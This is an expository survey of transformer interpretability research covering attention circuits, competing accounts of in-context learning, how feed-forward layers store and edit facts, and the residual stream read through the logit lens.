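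They also compared four languages. The same heads were often involved in all four but received different signals, and related languages tended to have more similar circuits. A label such as "this head copies the indirect object" would apply in all four languages but would not describe how the head finds the right name in any of them.

Most signals used a single pair of directions, which makes them simpler than whole heads but not always interpretable. An automatic test applied a modest standard, checking whether a label could distinguish a signal's strongest contexts from random ones. The share of signals that passed was 63% in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

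To explain the attention weights in attribution graphs, Kamath and colleagues (2025) use the features of a learned dictionary instead of directions taken from the head's matrix. If x is a sum of feature directions fᵢ with activities aᵢ, and y is a sum of gⱼ with activities bⱼ, the score becomes

Σ aᵢbⱼ(fᵢW_Q W_Kᵀgⱼᵀ)

Each term corresponds to a pair of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. In a multiple-choice question, for example, a feature that represents being about to answer can interact with a feature that represents a correct answer, which increases the attention weight on the correct option. But with 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, and the part of each vector that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct adds unlabeled terms.

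A pair of features can also affect several heads at once, because each head has its own W_Q and W_K but reads the same residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise found operations spread over heads when they used parameter decomposition. Removing one head may therefore weaken several operations while leaving each partly working, so the effect wouldn't correspond to any one of them.

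## Three accounts of learning from examples in the prompt

Given a prompt with "hot: cold", "tall: short" and "early:", a language model will probably continue with "late". Its weights don't change, so whatever it learns about the task from the examples exists only in the activations of that run. Researchers call this in-context learning. They have described it as copying patterns, as gradient descent (the procedure that trains networks) running inside the forward pass, and as Bayesian inference about which task the prompt contains.

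Researchers also measure learning from examples in the prompt in two ways. Some count a model's correct answers after it has seen a few examples. Others measure how much better the model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the start. Part of the disagreement comes from this difference in measurement.

### Copying what came next last time

If a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. In "Mrs Dursley met Mrs", with each word as one token, it works with a head in an earlier layer in two steps:

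1. At every position, the earlier head attends to the preceding token and adds information about it to the residual stream. The position of "Dursley" now contains a record that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head compares its query with keys made from these records. The matching record is at "Dursley", so the head attends there, and its OV circuit raises the logit of "Dursley".

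The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore test for it with repeated sequences of random tokens. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. This definition covers more than one mechanism. In GPT-2, they saw signs of heads that instead find the position of the earlier "Mrs" and move one place forward.

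Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Their definition of induction heads included heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this drop rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A drop of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. They never formed in one-layer models, which can't carry out the two steps, and those models developed little in-context learning.

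The models' mistakes also changed. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, they got better at completing "Dursleys" once it had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because the models are learning to combine layers in general, which could produce both. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the preceding position's key, which makes the first step of an induction head unnecessary. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it earlier. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

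"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations of induction heads in its largest models. It does describe heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that pass the random-token test and also do something more abstract. When the model processes a French sentence after its English version, one of these heads attends to the English word whose translation comes next. This makes it plausible that induction heads do more than repeat text, but a few examples can't show that they account for most in-context learning.

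### Heads that write a vector for the task

"Late" doesn't occur in the opening prompt, so literal copying can't produce it. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently proposed another mechanism, in which some attention heads write a vector that represents the task, called a function vector.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) looked for these heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, which might produce "hot: short" and "tall: cold", so that the examples no longer showed the task. Finally, they inserted the head's average output while the model ran on a shuffled prompt and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs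 of the top 2% of heads by this measure. In most of the models, adding this vector to the hidden states a third of the way through the layers restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

The function vector heads were mostly different from the induction heads. In seven models, the top 2% of each kind had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But a typical function vector head scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads, so an experiment that removes induction heads may also remove function vector heads.

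To separate the effects of induction heads and function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated the strongest heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads lowered it substantially, and the difference between the effects of removing each kind grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

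The result reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, which is how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. So the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Induction heads help a model use repetition in ordinary text, while answering a question after ten examples depends more on function vectors.

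However, the comparison somewhat favors function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on answers to tasks of this kind but selected induction heads by their attention to random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

The two kinds of head may also be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function vector head become an induction head. They speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Removing induction heads during training would test this.

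The function-vector account describes what some attention heads output once the model has identified the task, but it doesn't explain how the model computes the vector from ten examples.

### How attention can take a step of gradient descent

In ordinary training, a model learns from examples when gradient descent changes its weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can produce the same prediction as gradient descent without changing any weights.

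Suppose the examples are pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the aim is to find a w for which wx predicts y. The error is ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)², and its slope with respect to w is Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. Gradient descent moves w against the slope by a step size η. Starting from w = 0, one step gives

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

The prediction for a query x_q is therefore

wx_q = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_q)

This is also the output of an attention head that has no softmax, with x_q as its query, the xᵢ as keys and the ηyᵢ as values. The same formula holds when each x is a list of numbers. (von Oswald and colleagues also divide by the number of examples, which η includes here.)

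For the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and the query 3, the sum is 2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) = 30, so η = 0.1 gives 3 and η = 0.2 gives 6. Doubling fits both examples, so 6 is the right answer. But η = 0.2 is exact here only because the squares of the two inputs add to 5, and 0.2 is 1/5. With the examples 1 → 2 and 3 → 6, the same step size gives w = 4 and a prediction of 12.

More layers can take more steps of gradient descent by changing the data. With η = 0.1, the first step corresponds to w = 1, which predicts 1 and 2 for the two examples and leaves errors of 1 and 2. The first layer replaces the answers 2 and 4 with these errors, and the second layer applies the formula to them. This gives 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, which raises the prediction from 3 to 4.5, the same result as two ordinary steps of gradient descent.

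Softmax breaks the exact equivalence. It turns the scores 3 and 6 into weights of 0.05 and 0.95, so the output for the values 2 and 4 is 3.9. No scores could produce an output of 6, because a weighted average of 2 and 4 lies between them.

The proof only shows that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained attention layers without softmax on a constant supply of new regression problems. A single layer learned these weights, apart from a difference in scale. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. Models with softmax and normalisation matched less well.

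*An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) describes a theoretical analysis of training, which found that a simplified transformer trained on random regression problems learns linear functions in context. All of these models learned from prompts of regression examples rather than from the ordinary text used to train language models.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

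Pretrained language models may therefore do something else. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) tested this on LLaMA-7B. It compared the model's predictions when a few labelled examples were in the prompt with its predictions after fine-tuning on the same examples with gradient descent.

Prompting and fine-tuning gave considerably different results. On a task of sorting news by topic, their lists of the ten most likely next tokens had less in common than the lists for two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. Its accuracy on the news task rose from 42% with 8 examples to 69% with 512, which the paper describes as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples.

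This is good evidence that prompting isn't equivalent to fine-tuning the model. It is weaker evidence against the idea that some layers carry out steps like those above, because those steps would adjust a small implicit model, and nobody knows where in the network it would be. Shen and colleagues also found a similar gap when they fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, but they couldn't test every possible part of the network. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

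They also point out that the sum in the formula doesn't depend on the order of the examples, while the model's answers do. They found that order affected prompting more than fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning used versions of gradient descent that are sensitive to order. This rules out an exact match with the simplest construction. However, a mask stops each example from drawing on later ones, so a model that took several steps could give different answers for different orders even if every layer followed the formula.

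They also object that the constructed query and key matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, whereas the real matrices contain far fewer values near zero. But the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, and rotating them would fill the constructed matrices with nonzero numbers, so the number of zeros is weak evidence either way.

### Inferring which task produced the examples

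Xie and colleagues (2021) described in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. In their account, every text comes from some hidden concept or task, and training teaches a model which tasks are common and what text each produces. The examples in a prompt then change the probability of each task, and the model's prediction averages over the tasks:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, query) · P(task | examples)

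Suppose the only possible tasks are "add two", with a prior probability of 0.8, and "double", with 0.2. Each task produces its correct answer with a probability of 0.9 and any particular wrong one with 0.01. The example 2 → 4 fits both tasks equally well and changes nothing. The example 1 → 2 fits only doubling, whose probability rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.96

For the query 3, the model would give 6 a probability of 0.86 and 5 a probability of 0.05. On this account, the examples mostly help the model identify a task it has already learned, which would explain why so few are enough.

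The Bayesian account is hard to test on ordinary text because nobody knows the tasks or their prior probabilities. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) therefore uses data for which the correct Bayesian behaviour is known, such as flips of a biased coin. The order of the flips carries no information about the bias (a property called exchangeability), so a Bayesian who knows this must ignore the order.

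Such a Bayesian must also satisfy the martingale property, which means that predictions must not change on average when the predictor generates additional data itself. Suppose all biases are equally likely at first. After 3 heads in 4 flips, the probability of heads is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. If the predictor now makes up a fifth flip, the probability becomes 5/7 after heads and 4/7 after tails. The average is

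2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

which is the same as before. A predictor whose average changes has learned something from data it invented.

Falck and colleagues had six models, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4, continue sequences of this kind. With 50 observed flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 often did not. With 100 generated flips, models fell outside the range more often. In the main test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. If the models were Bayesian, their uncertainty would also shrink at a known rate as they saw more data, but for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank too slowly.

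Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. This is well supported as a claim about exact inference on such data. The long sequences are less informative than the short ones because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one error in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues raise this problem themselves, so they rely mainly on short sequences.

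Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that sensitivity to order measurably increases a model's loss compared with an exact Bayesian's, but doesn't refute the Bayesian account. For instance, if the correct probability of heads is 2/3 and a model gives 0.6, its loss is higher by about 0.01 per flip on average. A model can therefore violate exchangeability and still predict almost as well as an exact Bayesian. But this is a weaker claim, because good predictions don't show that a model represents possible tasks and updates their probabilities.

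A Bayesian model could also have good reason to be sensitive to order. Text often contains trends, so a model that assigns some probability to the data not being coin flips might reasonably give more weight to recent examples. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that de Finetti's theorem, which rewrites order-independent predictions as an average over hidden distributions, applies to a transformer only if the transformer's predictions are exchangeable. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) makes predictions independent of the order of the examples when the model is used, which takes more computation but no further training.

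The Bayesian account is empty if it allows any prior. Every language model assigns a probability to every text by multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens, so its next-token predictions always agree with this overall distribution, however bad the model is. The account is informative about a model only if it specifies which tasks the prior covers and how probable each one is.

### The claim that transformers are Bayesian networks

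Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, makes a much broader claim about the architecture. A Bayesian network represents how the probabilities of several statements depend on each other. Belief propagation is a method of calculating them, in which every statement repeatedly updates its probability using those of its neighbours. Two independent pieces of evidence that give a statement probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 combine to

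(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.90

Adding the logarithms of the odds and applying the sigmoid function σ gives the same result. Coppola describes attention as gathering the neighbours' probabilities and the feed-forward layer as combining them.

He presents a proof that this holds for every transformer with sigmoid neurons, whatever its weights. The proof relies on the weights defining some network on which the transformer carries out a weighted form of belief propagation. But a description that fits random weights as well as trained ones can't explain what a model has learned. The network also need not represent the task in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that a model's answers are correct Bayesian answers.

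A second, more specific theorem shows that a transformer with constructed weights can calculate exact probabilities on any network without loops. Coppola also reports training small transformers on such problems and getting within three decimal places of the exact values. Like von Oswald and colleagues' regression experiments, these results show that the architecture can do a particular calculation and that training on that calculation can produce it.

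Coppola checked the proofs with a computer program, so the derivations are unlikely to contain mistakes. The check doesn't show that the definitions describe language models, most of which don't use sigmoid neurons. The theorems are also about reasoning over a given set of statements, so they don't address Falck and colleagues' measurements or explain learning from examples in a prompt.

### Whether the accounts conflict

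Bayesian inference and gradient descent can both be correct, at different ones of Marr's levels. Suppose a model has to estimate w from noisy examples, and values of w near zero are more likely in advance. If the noise and the prior both follow bell curves, the Bayesian estimate is

w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λ)

where λ is the variance of the noise divided by that of the prior. For the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, this is 10/(5 + λ), while one gradient step gives 10η. With λ = 5 and η = 0.1, both predict 3 for the query 3. With λ = 0, meaning no noise, and η = 0.2, both predict 6. In these cases, the Bayesian formula specifies the answer and the gradient step is a way of calculating it.

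However, the agreement depends on the examples. The table adds a third example, 4 → 8, and keeps λ = 5 and η = 0.1. It also includes a simple form of pattern copying, which repeats the answer of the closest example.

| Method | Prediction for 3 from two examples | Prediction for 3 from three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the closest example's answer | 4 | 4 or 8 |
| One gradient step | 3 | 12.6 |
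| Bayesian estimate | 3 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian estimate moves closer to 6, while the gradient step overshoots because its size is fixed. Shen and colleagues similarly object that the constructed weights would have to change with the number of examples. A model that takes many suitably small steps would end up near 6 in both cases. Shen and colleagues also report that Akyürek and colleagues found behaviour like gradient descent only in small regression models, and nearly optimal Bayesian behaviour in larger ones.

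Pattern copying and gradient descent can also coincide. Suppose each token's vector has a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere, so that the dot product of two tokens is 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. Each token serves as an x, and the next token is its y. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared twice and "Mrs Potter" once, a gradient step with η = 1 gives "Dursley" a score of 2 and "Potter" a score of 1 after "Mrs". An induction head that attends equally to all three earlier continuations gives the two names weights of 2/3 and 1/3, in the same 2:1 ratio.

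Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of gradient descent. When they presented x and y as separate tokens, a two-layer model seemed to combine each pair in its first layer, much as the first step of induction does, and take a gradient step in its second.

Function vectors are harder to reconcile with that construction. The sum η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_q) is different for every query, and the construction never writes w as a separate vector. A function vector is an average over many prompts with different queries, yet it can make a model perform the task even when the examples are useless. This fits the idea that the model identifies a task and then carries it out, although the calculation that identifies the task could be Bayesian, gradient-like or neither.

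Changing answers in the prompt could help distinguish these possibilities. In the gradient formula, raising yᵢ by 1 always changes the prediction by η(xᵢ · x_q), however many other examples there are. If a model is choosing between known tasks, one odd answer among ten clear ones should hardly affect the prediction, but several odd answers that fit another task should change it abruptly.

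## Feed-forward layers as stores of facts

When a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", the answer isn't in the prompt, so it must come from the weights. A common description of the transformer is that attention moves information and feed-forward layers store knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues describe it in much the same way in their 2026 survey. The claim about attention partly follows from the arithmetic, since attention is the only step that moves information between positions. The claim that feed-forward layers store knowledge needs evidence, and what counts as evidence depends on what "store" means.

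### One neuron as a key and a value

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpret the layer's sum over neurons as a lookup in a memory:

FF(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

A feed-forward neuron's input weights k are its key, and its output weights v are its value. The dot product of the input x and the key measures how well they match, and the resulting activation sets how much of the value the layer adds. An attention head also adds up values according to how well keys match, but it computes its keys and values from the prompt. A feed-forward layer's keys and values are fixed after training, so they can contain information that isn't in the prompt.

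Neuron B of the two-neuron toy model has the key (1, −1) and the value (−3, 1). After "the", the input is (2, 0), so the match is 2 and the neuron adds (−6, 2). Multiplying the value by the unembedding matrix gives logits of −4 for "the", 4 for "cat" and −2 for "sat", so the value promotes "cat". The neuron therefore holds the association that "cat" follows "the". At the next position the match is −0.66, which ReLU turns into zero, so the neuron adds nothing.

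Neuron A also has a key and a value, although it is equally active on every prompt made of "the" and "cat". The formula fits any feed-forward layer, even one with random weights, so it can't show by itself that the layer is a memory. In gated layers, the activation depends on two matches instead of one, and the layer subtracts the value when the activation is negative.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Annotators read the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most strongly. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In lower layers these were mostly patterns of wording, such as texts ending in "substitutes", while upper layers had more patterns of topic, such as texts about television shows.

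The evidence for the values is weaker. One neuron's value promotes "part", which was the next word in 92% of the neuron's 50 best matches, such as "owing in large part". But in any layer, the value's top token agreed with the word after the best match for at most 3.5% of neurons, though chance would give only 0.0004%. In the lower ten layers, almost none agreed. A layer also rarely works like a table that returns one entry. Hundreds of its neurons are active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual neuron.

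### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues (2022) claimed that two to five neurons hold a fact such as Canada's capital. They scored a neuron by raising its activation from zero to its actual value w and adding up the slope of the right answer's probability P along the way. If only that neuron changes, the exact score is

w ∫₀¹ P′(γw) dγ = P(w) − P(0)

which is the drop in probability from ablating the neuron. When they set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, the right answer became less likely, and the probabilities of other tokens changed little.

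*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, it identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, which has no grammatical number but tends to precede plural nouns. These interventions overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.7% and 47.9%, depending on the model and dataset.

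The same kind of neuron could store both grammar and facts, since a key-value memory could hold both. The low success rates are stronger evidence against the fact-storage view, because they show that a handful of neurons can shift the probability of an answer without determining it.

### Tracing and editing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in whole layers instead. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of patching with three runs. For the Eiffel Tower, it would work as follows:

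1. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. They add random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one saved hidden state. The resulting rise in the probability of "Paris" is that state's indirect effect.

Averaged across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in the example) at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt.

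They tested this by rewriting facts with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Let k be the row of neuron activations at "Tower" in one layer and W the layer's down-projection, so that the layer's output is Wk. ROME first searches for an output v that makes the model answer, say, "Rome", with little effect on what else it predicts about the tower. It then changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

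where C records which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text. Multiplying the added term by k cancels the denominator and leaves v − Wk, so W′k = v.

Suppose C is the identity matrix, k is (1, 0), and the edit should change the output for k from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A subject with the activations (0, 1) keeps its output. The activations (0.6, 0.8) overlap with k, so the output for a subject with those activations shifts by 0.6 × (−1, 1). C⁻¹ is meant to reduce such side effects for activations that are common in text.

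After the edits, GPT-2 XL assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 100% of the edited prompts and 96% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. After edits to knowledge neurons, the new answer was more probable than the old one on only 29% of prompts, compared with 22% before editing.

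ROME's success is evidence about layers more than about individual neurons. Geva and colleagues assign each key to one neuron, but in ROME a key is a pattern of activity across all the neurons in the layer, and an edit can change the output weights of every one of them.

### Why the best place to edit may be somewhere else

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing effects barely helped predict edit success for 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, although editing should work best where tracing locates a fact if tracing finds where the fact is stored. For many of these facts, tracing located the fact outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT edit this model, but edits within that range still worked. At layer 6, stronger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained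 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

A ceiling effect partly explains this result. ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer alone explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

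Both findings can hold because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose four layers add 0, 3, 2 and 0 to the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". The total is 5, and tracing would identify the second and third layers. If an edit makes the fourth layer add −8, the total falls to −3 and the model answers "Rome", even though the second and third layers are unchanged. ROME is well suited to making such an edit because it searches for any output that produces the new answer. Hase and colleagues summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact.

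The example leaves out how later layers depend on what earlier ones write, which is why Hase and colleagues find it surprising that editing works at so many layers. The relation between tracing and editing success also differs between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing success varied together across layers in one of these models (a correlation of 0.98) but only weakly in another (0.33). These correlations compare layers, however, and a method that finds a good layer on average may still not find the best one for a particular fact.

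Tracing can place the same fact at different layers when the prompt is worded differently. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and at layer 20 for a third wording. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes using gradients instead of tracing to choose which layer to edit.

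### What an edited model knows

Niu and colleagues also checked whether ROME's edits behave like knowledge. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still linked Ottawa to Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

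Meng and colleagues acknowledged that the two directions of a fact need separate edits. A student who has learned vocabulary from French to English may also fail from English to French, but most people would still say the student knows something. The dispute over whether such one-way associations count as knowledge is partly about what the word means. The tests do show that an edit changes fewer of a model's related answers than a change of mind would in a person. Niu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that edits carried over to paraphrases about 90% of the time but to consequences only about 50% of the time. For example, if an edit changes where someone studied to Harvard, the model should also place their studies in Boston.

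But an edit's failure to spread isn't direct evidence about facts learned in training. ROME writes one association into one matrix, whereas a model may have learned "Ottawa" and "tooth pain" from many sentences that each changed different weights.

### Attention also holds associations

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between chosen positions to trace how a model recalls a fact in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject at its last token. Information about the relation, such as "is in the city of", reaches the end of the prompt, and attention heads there then extract the answer from the subject's position. The weights of these heads often contain the mapping from subject to answer. If a head's OV circuit turns the vector at "Tower" into one that promotes "Paris", the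 head both moves information and supplies part of the fact.

According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), several attention heads contribute to the answer, and their contributions add up. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", some heads might add 2 to the logits of both "basketball" and "Chicago" because of the name, while others add 2 to "basketball" and "tennis" because of "sport". "Basketball" then has the highest total, 4, although neither group of heads singles it out. Other heads mostly pass along a word from the prompt. For example, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two heads in GPT-2 Small that carry a country's name to the end of the prompt when the question is about its capital.

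The balance between feed-forward and attention layers may differ between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on several families. In GPT and LLaMA models, the largest effects at the subject's last token came from early feed-forward layers, as in earlier work, but in Qwen models they came from early attention. The DeepSeek model in their main comparison, which is built on a Qwen model, behaved like Qwen. However, freezing the attention outputs in their noisy state hardly reduced the effect in the Qwen and DeepSeek models. Only a stronger intervention, which set the outputs of five layers to zero, supported the finding about early attention.

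Even then, early attention may matter because it carries information from "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower", which later layers need to identify the tower in the prompt. Restoring or removing early attention's output can't show whether it does this or stores the fact.

People who edit facts in a model have a practical reason to prefer feed-forward layers, wherever the facts are stored. Attention writes a mixture of information from other positions, so an association installed in attention layers can't be kept local, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out. The fact that most edits target feed-forward layers is therefore weak evidence about where models store most of their facts.

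### Several routes to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked how many layers a model needs to retrieve a fact. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which the model could answer "German" without further processing the vectors at the name. They then skipped as many earlier layers as possible by passing the output of one layer directly to a much later one. They gave the skipped layers the vectors for Bill Gates, so that any information those layers passed on would point to "English".

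In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, recalling most facts required more than one layer, and these layers were often not adjacent. For most facts, at least one other set of layers, usually larger and later in the model, also produced the same answer. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by changing one of the necessary steps, regardless of where the fact is located.

This is good evidence against the idea that each fact is stored in a single layer. It doesn't show whether attention or feed-forward layers store the facts, because each step in a path includes both. The model may also rarely use the alternative routes, since skipping layers gives the remaining ones inputs they would not normally receive.

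*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still says there is strong evidence that feed-forward layers are a locus of factual storage. That claim is compatible with these results if "a locus" means the layers as a group.

### Readable, necessary or editable

"Stored in" can mean that one can read the fact off a part of the model, that the model needs that part to answer, or that changing the part's weights changes the answer. The experiments support different senses:

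| Experiment | Sense it supports |
|---|---|
| Tokens promoted by a neuron's output weights | Readable, for a small share of neurons in upper layers |
| Causal tracing | Readable by the layers that follow |
| Setting knowledge neurons to zero | Necessary for the full probability, rarely for the answer |
| Skipping layers | Necessary within one route, while others may remain |
| ROME | Editable, in almost any layer |

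Causal tracing shows that restoring one state is enough to bring back much of the answer, but not that the state is necessary, since restoring other states might do the same. Meng and colleagues came closer to testing necessity when they restored a state while holding later feed-forward outputs at their values from the noisy run. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, whereas freezing attention made no similar difference.

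For GPT-style models, the evidence supports describing early and middle feed-forward layers, as a group, as stores of facts in all three senses. The case is much weaker for any single layer, since editing a layer can often change a fact that tracing locates elsewhere, and it is weakest for single neurons. Attention does move information, but some of the heads that move a subject's vector also have part of the answer in their weights.

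## The residual stream and what happens across layers

Hochman and colleagues traced how a model retrieves a fact and found that it often still answered correctly when they passed one layer's output directly to a much later layer. This is possible because all layers add to the same residual stream. Researchers have described the layers as sharing a channel, as gradually improving a guess, and as a sequence of stages that do different work.

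### Channel, guess or stages

Elhage and colleagues proposed the channel description in their 2021 study of small transformers. Each component reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. A neuron can therefore directly affect another neuron many layers later through the dot product of their vectors, as transcoder features do. A component in between can cancel this effect by adding the negative of what the first neuron wrote. The channel is also crowded, because many models have four neurons per layer for every dimension of the stream. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have already written to it.

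This description follows from each layer adding its output to the residual stream, so it holds even for a model with random weights. It leaves open what the layers add and in what order.

The other two descriptions are claims about trained models. If the layers refine a guess, the vector should contain a provisional prediction early on, and each layer should correct it slightly, so neighbouring layers would do similar work. If the layers form stages, their order should matter and the vectors should change character at certain depths.

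### Reading predictions from the middle layers

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats a vector from the middle of a model as if it were the final one:

1. Take the residual vector at one position after some layer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation and multiply the result by the unembedding matrix.
3. Turn the logits into probabilities with softmax and list the most probable tokens.

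In the toy model with the vocabulary "the", "cat" and "sat", the lens gives these probabilities for the token that the model finally predicts:

| Vector | "cat" after "the" | "sat" after "the cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| After attention | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Final vector | 0.997 | 0.905 |

The right-hand column looks like steady refinement, but in the left-hand column the prediction gets worse and then improves abruptly. The vector (2, 0) after the attention step favours the wrong tokens, but it also activates neuron B, which writes the answer. An intermediate vector has to serve as input to later layers and need not resemble a prediction.

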